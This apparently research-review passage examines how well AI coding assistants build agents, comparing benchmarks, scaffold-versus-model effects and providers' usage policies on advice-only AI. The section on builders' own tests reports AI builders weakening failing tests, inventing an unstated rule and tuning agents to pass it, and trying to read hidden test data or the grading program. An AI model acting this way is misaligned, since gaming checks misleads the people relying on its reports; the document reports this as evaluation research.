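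Only the improvement from 21 to 39 came from a better scaffold. With the stored solutions, the builder did the work instead of the target model, and those solutions would do little to help GPT-3.5 with a new problem. Each set of notes had only one run, so even the improvement to 39 is approximate. The scores are also outdated as a guide to agent building, because newer tests require agents that deal with customers, records and payments.

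### Seven jobs for a business client

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues at the company Uniphore, 2026) describes a test that resembles paid work for a client. The seven tasks are to build agents that check supplier invoices, review contracts, answer questions about a customer database, turn phone calls into structured records, make slides, handle airline reservations and help bank customers.

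The builder starts with a broad description of the job. It can question a simulated client, which is another language model that has the company's policies and reveals details only when asked. It can also explore a copy of the company's systems with sample data, which is deliberately incomplete. In the invoice task, for example, the data omits several kinds of fault, so the builder has to ask which invoices the company wants to stop. The builder then writes, tests and submits the agent, and the researchers run it on 10 to 97 hidden cases with new data.

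Each model builds an agent for each task three times. For every hidden case, the researchers take the lowest result among the three builds, then average these over the cases. Suppose there are only two invoices:

| | Build 1 | Build 2 | Build 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Invoice B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The score is (0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.35, although the ordinary average of all six results is 0.65. In the real test, each build also attempts every case three times, so the lowest result is averaged over all 27 ways of picking one attempt from each build.

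A build that doesn't work scores zero on every case, so one is enough to reduce the whole task's score to zero. In the researchers' own scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6's airline agents averaged 40% but scored 0% by this measure. This score therefore reflects how reliably a model builds good agents. It understates what someone can expect from a single attempt, and understates even more what they could get by building three agents and keeping the best, if they could tell which was best.

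The best result overall was 59.1%, from Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 reached 33.3% in Codex.

| Agent to build | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Customer database | 74.1% | 1.0% |
| Phone call records | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Airline reservations | 66.3% | 22.9% |
| Contract review | 54.0% | 24.2% |
| Slides | 43.8% | 39.6% |
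| Bank customers | 24.3% | 1.1% |
| **Average** | **59.1%** | **33.3%** |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, both scored 0%. Both built some agents that worked, with ordinary averages of 10.4% and 4.9%, but in every task, each case had a complete failure in at least one of the three builds. Kimi K3, a much stronger downloadable model, scored 31.3%.

Some of these grades are less reliable than others. Programs check the airline and banking results, but a language model grades all the answers about the customer database and part of the work in the other four tasks. Language models can grade too generously, as Wang and colleagues found with trading code.

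### Questions the builder never asked

Srivastava and colleagues counted how many of the client's requirements each builder uncovered. Claude Opus 5 found 65%, more than any other model, while people doing the same tasks found 83%. The researchers then removed the client and put all the requirements in the task description. In the researchers' own scaffold, this raised Opus 5's score from 44.7% to 62.5%. They did not test this increase statistically, but it suggests that missing information caused a good part of the failures. Even with full information, the model did not succeed reliably.

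A person who asks a chat assistant for an agent is both the client and the user, so they already know what they want, but this helps only if they mention it. The swimmer who asked for an email whenever the page changed knew that a holiday banner did not matter but left this out of the request, so the assistant could have learned it only by asking a follow-up question.

*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) made the information harder to find. Each of its 53 tasks is to build a customer service agent for an airline, shop, telephone company or bank. The rules are scattered through handbooks, emails, spreadsheets, recordings and old support conversations, and in some tasks a simulated client has the rest. The agent also has to stay within a budget for each conversation, so the builder can't just use the most expensive target model.

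Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code again did best, but its agents passed only 23.9% of the hidden tests. Reference agents, which an expert built with a model's help, passed 82.2%. The expert already knew the rules that the other builders had to discover, so 82.2% is closer to a ceiling than to what an ordinary developer would achieve.

The overall score is low mainly because of banking, which supplies 35 of the 53 tasks. Opus 5's agents passed 5.9% of the banking tests, compared with 48.2% for the telephone company, 55.9% for the airline and 72.8% for the shop. If the four businesses counted equally, the average would be about 46%. The banking rules contain 2,969 separate facts, while no other business's rules contain more than 155.

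In the largest banking tasks, the builders opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files. They searched for keywords and worked from the results. This is often a good way to find something in code, but it misses a rule that someone mentioned once in a support call. Only 0.3% of the builders' actions involved talking to the client. One builder searched three times for a memo about a minimum deposit, treated its absence as part of the task, and submitted its agent. The client would have supplied the figure, $2,500, if asked.

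When a client held some of the requirements, builders that asked no questions produced agents that scored 0.16 on average, compared with 0.50 for builders that asked at least four. The questions may not explain the whole difference, since builders that ask good questions may also be better at the rest of the job.

Opus 5 took an average of 3.6 hours and $42 to build each agent. GPT-5.6 Sol took 48 minutes and $18, and its agents passed 22.0% of the tests, almost as many as Opus 5's agents did.

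### Tests that the builder writes for itself

A model that can't see the hidden tests for the agent it is building has to write its own. Srivastava and colleagues compared scores on both sets of tests for 13 of Claude Opus 4.8's builds. As the model revised its agents, their scores rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points on its own tests and 3.2 points on the hidden tests.

The model's tests were still somewhat useful. When a revision changed both scores, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. But in 6 of the 24 revisions, the model's own score rose while the hidden score did not change.

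One reason is that the builders' tests were too easy. Across the seven models, 65% of builds reached a near-perfect score on their own tests, and about a fifth did so before any revisions. A typical set had only seven or eight cases. The builder also bases the tests and the agent on the same understanding of the job. If it wrongly assumes that customers can cancel any ticket within a day, it will write an agent that allows this and a test that counts it as correct, so the agent will pass.

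Telling models to test and revise their agents made no reliable difference to the final scores. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's score in Codex fell from 33.3% to 22.3%, while Opus 5's score in Claude Code rose from 51.7% to 59.1%. With three builds per task, chance could explain both differences.

Shi and colleagues found that some builders made their tests worse. In six runs, when an agent failed a test, the builder weakened the test instead of changing the agent. In another run, the builder could not find a document that the records mentioned, so it invented the missing rule, wrote a test for it, and adjusted the agent until it passed. GPT-4's script for the laboratory robot had similarly avoided errors by not carrying out the experiment.

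In 17% to 42% of runs in Shi and colleagues' study, depending on the model and coding tool, the builder tried to find test data, study the grading program or extract other hidden information. None of these attempts succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers where the builders couldn't access them.

For someone at home, a builder's report that its agent passes every test is therefore weak evidence that the agent works. Someone who knows the job could write a few test cases before seeing the agent, as in *FlowCheck*, and would probably learn more from them than from the report.

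### Improving a scaffold, or starting from nothing

Builders do much better when they can measure their progress on real examples. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Scale AI, gave five builder models this feedback in 111 runs on four tasks.

For each task, the builder receives a simple scaffold, a fixed target model and two sets of practice cases. It sees detailed results for one set and only the average score for the other. It can run the equivalent of four full passes through each set. It must then choose a final version, which the researchers test on hidden cases. Since the target model never changes, any improvement comes from the scaffold.

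Ursekar and colleagues report a normalized gain:

gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a scaffold's score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, the builder has achieved 0.30 of a possible 0.60 improvement, so the gain is 0.5. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 also gives 0.5. If the new scaffold is worse than the old one, the gain is negative.

The table shows the best average gain on each task and the score it implies. For comparison, the last column gives the highest score among five ready-made scaffolds using the same target model.

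| Task | Old score | Best gain | New score | Best ready-made scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA: questions about documents | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: research in a fixed collection | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench: jobs on a command line | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GAIA: questions that take several steps | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Claude Opus 5 achieved the largest gains on the first three tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the largest on GAIA. Because these were the best results from ten combinations of model and coding tool, luck probably inflated them a little. The weakest builder, GPT-5.6 Terra, barely improved the scaffolds for BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench.

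GAIA is the most relevant task for conversion because its starting scaffold does not work at all. The builder has to make an agent from nothing, so its gain is the new agent's score. All 20 runs in the main comparison produced a working agent, with average scores from 0.17 to 0.49 depending on the builder and its coding tool. One additional run with another tool scored zero.

The best of these agents was about as good as the best ready-made scaffold, since the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 is smaller than the noise in the test. However, the comparison favours the builders because they tuned their agents on GAIA questions, while the ready-made scaffolds were general products that nobody had adapted to the task.

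Earlier models were less successful with similar help. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 12 or 24 hours to build agents for maths, science, programming and command-line work, with feedback on practice problems. Their agents beat the human-built agent on average in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and task. Results also varied widely between runs. Three agents that Claude Opus 4.6 built for repairing software solved 60%, 51% and 22% of the problems. Some agents scored zero because they ran out of time before saving the answers they had found.

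The best agents in that study were simple. For maths and science, they asked the target model the same question many times and took a vote. For software, they ran a plain loop with a few tools. Builders in Shi and colleagues' study also nearly always chose a plain loop, but it was not always the best choice. When the researchers added a one-line hint to sort customers' requests by type and review each action, one builder's score on the telephone company tasks rose from 31% to 67%. So a person who knows a little about agent design may still be able to greatly improve the agents a model builds.

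### Scaffolds that replace the model

A builder can also write code that takes over part of the target model's job. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, to write scaffolds for playing text games (*AutoHarness*, 2026). Models often attempt illegal moves. Flash revised its code over a few rounds, using feedback from each game, and the finished scaffolds prevented every illegal move in 145 games. With these scaffolds, Flash played better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

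Lou and colleagues then had Gemini write the whole strategy as code, so no model was needed during play. On 16 one-player games, these programs earned a higher average reward than either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2, which chose each move as they played. Games suit this approach because they have clear rules and give feedback on every mistake. But the result shows that a model can sometimes achieve more by writing an agent's code than a stronger model can by choosing the agent's moves.

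Models can also revise the scaffold they run in. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model looks for patterns in its own failures, proposes small changes to its scaffold, and keeps those that pass a check for new faults. Three models each did this on three benchmarks, and all nine scaffolds improved, including on cases that weren't used to make the changes. The largest relative gain was 132%, which would raise a pass rate of 10% to about 23%. The scaffolds started out minimal, so they had plenty of room to improve.

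### Builders that could already act

The main limit of the recent tests is that the builders were not advice-only: they were coding agents, which run and revise their own programs. So none of these builds counts as a conversion, even though the resulting agents could act without approval, for example by changing a reservation in the test airline's database.

If a model returned only text, a person would have to carry all this information back and forth. The typical builder in Ursekar and colleagues' study requested only eight evaluations, so a person could manage to paste the results into a chat. Searching through 1,700 company files would be much harder, because the person would have to find and paste the right ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a text-only builder worked when another program ran its code, but the agents it built were far simpler than one that serves bank customers.

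The tests also provide little evidence of how much an assistant helps a beginner. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each of their seven tasks, giving them about four hours per attempt and access to Claude Code with Opus 4.8. On four tasks, the people's average score was higher than that of Opus 4.8 working alone, and on the other three it was lower. On the invoice task, both people scored 0.99, while the model averaged 0.72. On slides, the people averaged 0.54 and the model 0.70. Nobody worked without an assistant, so the results cannot show what the assistant added. They suggest that, on some tasks, a person working with a model can build a better agent than the model builds alone.

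Some models are newer than these builders, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Wang and colleagues tested on trading rules. Ursekar and colleagues also gave the OfficeQA task to five successive GPT models, and the gain rose with every release, from 0.03 to 0.49. Across five releases of Claude Opus, the gain rose less regularly and stayed between 0.37 and 0.59. A current model would probably build better agents than the ones in these tests, though better scores on practice cases would not necessarily mean that it asks its client more questions.

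## How much of an agent's ability comes from the scaffold and how much from the model?

Every gain in Ursekar and colleagues' tests came from the scaffold. Someone who converts a chat assistant into an agent can improve the scaffold by asking for better code, or improve the model by connecting the same code to a better one. If the scaffold supplies most of an agent's ability, a person with good code has most of the agent, but if the model supplies most of it, the code does little more than connect to something already capable.

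### Agents that ran but rarely finished

Auto-GPT could carry out its own decisions in March 2023, but it was much less competent than its publicity suggested. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), which compared several models inside an Auto-GPT-style agent, reported one of the more favourable early results. GPT-4 did best, and the agent beat specialised models that had learned the same decision tasks by imitation.

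Agents did badly at longer, more open-ended jobs in the Alignment Research Center's trials of GPT-4 and LangChain's run of BabyAGI. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported 100 trials in which GPT-4o, a newer model with suitable tools, attempted jobs such as installing a language model on a cloud account. It completed some of the steps but none of the jobs. It also failed all ten trials of machine learning engineering and fixed 19% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real faults reported in open-source software. Yet given 100 attempts at each of OpenAI's coding interview questions, it solved 95% at least once. GPT-4o could write code but not reliably carry out a long series of actions.

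Part of the difference arises because errors compound over many steps. If a job takes 50 steps and each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, the agent will finish 0.95^50 of its jobs, or about 8%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, it will finish about 61%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the effect is usually milder, but a modest improvement in the model can still turn an agent that usually fails into a useful one.

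Agents also repeat the same steps over and over and stray from their goals. The scaffold resends its notes to the model with every call. When the notes become too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold must cut or summarise them, and may remove part of the instructions or the record of a failed action. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still list forgotten instructions and repeated failures among the common faults of agents in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*.

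Resending the notes also makes the amount of text the model must read grow much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds k words to the notes and the scaffold resends them all every time, the model reads k × n(n + 1)/2 words over n steps. That is 55 × k words for 10 steps and 5,050 × k for 100, or about 92 times as much reading for ten times as many steps. This is still a problem. In a set of coding tests in *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the longest 5% of one small model's runs used about 83% of all the text it processed, and nearly all the text it processed was in runs that failed.

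### Training on whole tasks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a scaffold as "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent. It attributes much of the rapid improvement since late 2024 to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a developer gives the model a task, such as repairing faulty code, and tools to do it with. The model attempts the task many times, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the sequences of actions that passed more likely, so nobody has to write down what a good plan looks like.

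This works best where a program can check the result quickly, which is why agents have improved most at software. Reid and colleagues contrast software with law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, and with long-range planning, where early errors compound and there may be no correct plan to compare against.

Their account is plausible, but it explains a trend rather than reporting an experiment. In a more direct comparison, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested Qwen3-32B, a downloadable model, and a version that other researchers had trained further to imitate recorded agent runs. This training is not reinforcement learning, but it aims at the same skill. The table shows the percentage of the 500 checked faults in SWE-bench Verified that each version fixed.

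| Scaffold | Original model | After training on agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, which produced the training runs | 29.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Code | 23.2 | 44.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| OpenCode | 18.4 | 8.4 |

In three of the four scaffolds, training raised the score by 21 to 30 percentage points with the scaffold unchanged. The largest gain was in mini-SWE-agent, which wasn't used in training. In OpenCode the score fell because the trained model wrote its requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. A model can therefore have the necessary ability and still fail because its output format doesn't match the scaffold's.

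### A hundred lines of code

mini-SWE-agent is hardly more complicated than the swimmer's model-driven checker. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven scaffolds and found that this one needs only about 100 lines. It has a loop, a prompt template, a list of past messages, limits on steps and spending, and a single tool that runs any command. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although developers obtained the scores themselves, using different models.

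Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results, makes it possible to compare scaffolds with the same model inside:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
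| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.3 |

Opus 4.5 gained only 1.2 points from the best of the larger scaffolds, while Sonnet 4.5 gained 7.6. Changing the model can raise the score far more. The same small scaffold scored 8.0 with the original Qwen3-32B in Thangarajah and colleagues' tests and 77.8 with Opus 4.5 here. The two tests probably used different settings, but that is very unlikely to explain a 70-point difference.

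METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found something similar when it compared these two commercial scaffolds with METR's own by the length of the tasks that agents could complete. METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the effect of chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold, a plain loop, in 50.7% of samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5%. However, people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, so tests without a user may miss some of their benefits.

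A good scaffold for one model can be a poor one for another. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, asked agents to rerun the code behind 39 published research results. GPT-5.4 answered 94.9% correctly in Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a general scaffold that some of the same researchers had built. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 100% there and 92.3% in Claude Code.

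Nadgir and colleagues looked for the reason in records of the runs and found that the scaffold changed how the model worked. When the original code failed, agents that repaired the specific fault succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the program. Repairs were much more common in Codex than in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 also took 56% of its answers from pictures of graphs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex, and reading a graph as a last resort often gave the wrong answer.

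Developers may also train their models to suit their own scaffolds. On ten long tasks in *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 in the researchers' scaffold and 71.3 in Anthropic's. The scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro changed by less than four points in any of the three scaffolds tested. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because there were only ten tasks and only one of the three models improved substantially.

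### Reading a two-by-two table

Separating the scaffold's contribution from the model's requires testing at least two models with each of at least two scaffolds. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, for a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6. The scaffolds are Terminus 2, which is general-purpose, and Terminus-KIRA, which engineers tuned by hand.

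| | Terminus 2 | Terminus-KIRA | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3 | 33.7 | +5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9 | 74.7 | +11.8 |
| **Gain from the model** | **+34.6** | **+41.0** | |

The last column gives the effect of changing only the scaffold, and the bottom row gives the effect of changing only the model. Changing the model raised the score three to six times as much as changing the scaffold did. The weaker model in the tuned scaffold still scored far below the stronger model in the general one.

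If the gains from the better scaffold and the better model simply added up, the agent with both would score 28.3 + 5.4 + 34.6 = 68.3. It scored 74.7, which is 6.4 points higher. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it means that the better scaffold helped the better model more than it helped the weaker one.

Whether stronger models benefit more from scaffolds depends on how the gain is measured, though. Terminus-KIRA raised both models' scores by about 19% relative to their starting values, so by that measure they benefited about equally. But it eliminated about 8% of Haiku's failures and 32% of Opus's, so by that measure Opus, the stronger model, benefited much more.

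An automatic search found a still better scaffold for each model, scoring 37.6 with Haiku and 76.4 with Opus. Opus in the plainer scaffold still scored 25 points higher than Haiku in its best one. All these scores are now below the best reported. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* lists 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex on version 2.1 of the test, and 42.7% for Claude Opus 5 on the harder version 3.0.

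### Why studies reach opposite answers

Some researchers conclude that the scaffold matters more than the model. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software faults. The simplest scaffold had no error recovery. The most elaborate one compressed old notes, retried failed actions, checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

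| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Switching models within one scaffold changed them by 2.5 to 5 points. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores as the model did.

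But the researchers had chosen these models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close together, so the model's effect was bound to be small. If they had added the original Qwen3-32B, the model would almost certainly have mattered more than the scaffold. They limit their claim to models of similar ability doing long tasks, and within those limits the result is useful to anyone choosing between two leading models.

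*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports the opposite result with a wider range of models. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, about five times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a similar finding from Exgentic, an earlier comparison of five models and five agent designs on six benchmarks.

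The kind of task also matters. *When Agents Fail* reports scores for four models in four scaffolds, with four attempts at every task. For each benchmark, the table below gives the smallest and largest score gaps from changing only the model or only the scaffold.

| Task | Gap from changing the scaffold | Gap from changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| VitaBench: serving customers through several exchanges | 4–11 points | 18–26 points |
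| Terminal-Bench 2: jobs on a command line | 3–18 | 9–24 |
| SWE-bench: 45 software faults | 5–38 | 16–41 |
| LOCA-Bench: long planning tasks with an exact final result | 28–74 | 10–51 |

On the customer service tasks, even the smallest gap between models was larger than any gap between scaffolds. On the long planning tasks, the scaffold usually mattered more. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0 on these in the Codex scaffold and 12.7 in Pi. All four models did best in Codex on the planning tasks, but on the software faults, MiniMax's lowest score was in Codex, at 30.6, compared with 62.8 in OpenCode. So a chat assistant could not supply one scaffold that is best for every job.

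The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds will stop mattering as models improve. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) states that they will, after a search through ten new scaffolds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash found none better than Terminus 2, which already solved 70.8% of tasks. But ten candidates are few, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite another search that raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on an earlier version of the same test. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covered ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. On one measure of success, higher-scoring models varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73), but on another there was hardly any relationship (+0.16).

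Chance affects all such comparisons. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of whole scaffolds ran each combination only once or twice. Gaps of two or three points in any of these tables may be due to chance, but the gaps of 30 points or more are too large to dismiss as chance.

### Putting the difficult part into the code

The best evidence that the scaffold contributes to an agent's ability comes from small models doing repetitive work. Yang and colleagues tested three models small enough to run on local machines on seven routine jobs, such as auditing attendance records and monitoring stock. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, analyzed the small models' failures and rewrote their scaffolds. The researchers allowed $20 for each search for a better scaffold, then tested the resulting scaffolds on new cases.

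In one job, the agent reviews departments' equipment requests and keeps each department within budget. Gemma 4, one of the small models, got 75.0% of cases right in the general scaffold. Gemini's new scaffold gave Gemma a fixed list of steps, removed tools it did not need, and blocked it from sending the same message to the same person twice. Gemma's score rose to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's own 97.3% in the general scaffold, at 8% of Gemini's cost per case.

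| Model | General scaffold, average of seven jobs | Adapted scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 9.5 | 25.0 | +15.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 31.4 | 80.2 | +48.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7 | Not tested | |

With the adapted scaffold, Gemma made up most of its gap with Gemini, and each case cost about seven cents on average instead of $1.74. But Ministral still scored zero on two of the jobs after the adaptation, and Gemma reached only 45.6% on managing a shopping website, where Gemini scored 76.7%. Yang and colleagues didn't give Gemini an adapted scaffold, so their results don't show how much the best model would have improved with one.

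A scaffold can contain only procedures that a person or model can work out beforehand, and the gains were greatest where every case followed much the same procedure. When the researchers mixed more kinds of case into two of the jobs, the adapted scaffolds' average score fell from 89.1% to 68.0%.

Rodionov shows that putting a rule into code can help even when the agent already knows it, because the code applies it every time. His agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The instructions already told the agent to restart a game after losing it. When Rodionov moved this decision into a short script, the agent closed roughly 34% to 60% of its performance gap with a scaffold designed for these games.

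### What a chat assistant's code could contribute

GPT-4 could write an agent's loop in 2023, as BabyAGI shows, but it could seldom finish a long job when run inside one. The loop made the program an agent in the sense that it chose its own next step, but didn't make it good at reaching its goal. For open-ended work, most of that ability came later, from better models. A direct test would be to run Auto-GPT's original code with a current model. The results from mini-SWE-agent come close to this, because a chat assistant can easily write its short loop, and its score depends heavily on which model it uses.

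An agent that runs on a model needs the code the assistant writes, but that code is easy to produce, and similar code is already public. The owner can often get a much better agent just by changing the model's name in the code to that of a more capable one, if one is available through an API. The code still deserves some attention, because a scaffold that suits a model poorly can waste much of its ability, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4.

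A fixed program has no model, so all its competence must be in its code. Code alone is enough for the swimmer's page checker and for the games in Lou and colleagues' study, but not for a trading bot whose owner has no profitable rule to put in it.

Gemma's scaffolds fall between these cases. Gemini, the stronger model, worked out the procedure once, and Gemma then followed it. Gemini did this as an agent with access to test results, so it was not a conversion. But the finished budget agent would keep working without Gemini, at least until the company changed its procedure.

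## How easily was the advice-only boundary crossed, and was anyone guarding it?

None of the builders in these cases reports having to trick an assistant into writing an agent. This may be because the boundary was hard to defend, or because the companies behind the assistants never tried to defend it. Only the first explanation would count heavily against advice-only AI as a precaution. If the companies never tried, these cases show little about whether they could have succeeded.

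### What the providers allowed

OpenAI (2023) published terms of use on 14 March 2023, the day it released GPT-4. The terms let customers use the output "for any purpose", including selling it, if they obeyed the law and the other terms. They did not forbid generating code for an agent. Customers were responsible for the output, and OpenAI advised them to check it, including by human review where appropriate.

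Two of OpenAI's restrictions came close to prohibiting this use. Customers could not use output to develop models that competed with OpenAI's, but a scaffold like BabyAGI is not a model, and its owner pays OpenAI for every call. Customers also could not use a program to extract output except through the API. This ruled out the makeshift API that could have kept the swimmer's model-driven checker going, but the swimmer could comply by paying for OpenAI's API.

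Developers who built applications with OpenAI's models as the engine once had to submit them and wait for approval, according to the changelog in the company's *Usage policies* (2025). In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit programs for generating tweets. It stopped requiring developers to wait for approval on 25 October 2022 and to register their applications on 9 November, and said it would monitor for violations instead. When Nakajima connected BabyAGI to the API in March 2023, he no longer had to register it. The old review would not have covered fixed programs anyway, because they contain no model.

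The October 2025 version of the policies contains something closer to an advice-only rule. It bans "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and names 13 areas, including credit, medicine, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A bank that let a model refuse loans without human review would presumably break the rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers someone's own trading bot, because the list includes "financial activities" but a $100 trade is hardly high-stakes. OpenAI would also struggle to enforce the rule against a fixed program, because it receives the request for the code but no information from the machine that later runs it.

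Other developers' rules also focus on harm. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes a 2022 statement by OpenAI and two other companies that recommended banning uses that cause material harm, such as spam and fraud. It lists Anthropic among seven companies that shared their policies on misuse for a UK summit in November 2023. Writing an agent is not this kind of harm. Anthropic itself sells agents, and its usage reports list agent design as an ordinary activity.

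### Less than four months without tools

In June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI released an API that let programs query its models. Gwern recalled in a 2023 online discussion that within a few weeks someone had connected the API to a command line and tried to make the model autonomous. So people could already connect OpenAI's models to other software before ChatGPT, and only the chat page that most people later used was limited to advice.

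The chat page soon changed too:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which returns only text |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, along with tools for browsing and running code, at first for a small group |
| July 2023 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers get the tool for running code |
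| October 2024 | Anthropic releases a version of Claude that can operate a computer's mouse and keyboard |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex |
| July 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent |

ChatGPT was therefore clearly without tools for 113 days, and it could run on GPT-4 for only nine of them. Nakajima's thread about BabyAGI appeared six days after OpenAI announced plugins. This leaves a very short period for a clean historical test of the old argument, with a leading assistant that could only talk.

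The change was slower for users than these dates suggest. Most had no access to the first tools, and many conversations still involve none. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3% in Codex. In the other ChatGPT turns, the assistant only replied. Someone can still get an agent from text alone, but knowing that ChatGPT wrote the code is no longer enough to tell whether it also ran and tested it. That would require a record of the conversation.

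### How many people do this?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish statistics on what people ask for, but neither reports how many people ask for an agent's code.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from individual ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026. According to OpenAI's guide to the data, its label for computer programming is merged with calculation and data analysis under "Technical help", so a request for a program like BabyAGI can't be distinguished from a request to fix a spreadsheet. Gizmodo reported that programming made up 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's large 2025 study, but that figure doesn't separate agents from other code either.

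Even with a finer label, requests for agents might be too rare to measure reliably in these statistics, though many people could be making them. OpenAI's guide describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month, so if one message in 10,000 asked for an agent, the sample would contain about ten such messages. But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion, and one user in 10,000 would be more than 100,000 people.

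The data also omit Codex and company accounts, where much of this work probably happens. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Codex is likely drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that about a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical work, such as apps and scripts. This figure combines ordinary chat with Cowork, an agent for office tasks, so it doesn't show how much of that work came from advice-only use. In Claude Code, "AI agent design" and "quant trading" were among the kinds of request that rose most at weekends. This suggests that people build agents and trading programs as a hobby, but the report gives no share for either, so both could still be rare.

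Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main activity. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together made up 5%. That is a poor estimate of agent building, because it includes ordinary tests and probably omits sessions spent writing a new agent, which would fall under building something new (25%).

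Outside researchers can rarely use the data to answer a better question. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of this data and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed studies that Anthropic then ran on its usage data. A similar study could count the replies that contain a loop calling a language model, but it would not show whether anyone ran the code.

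### What people do when they can buy an agent

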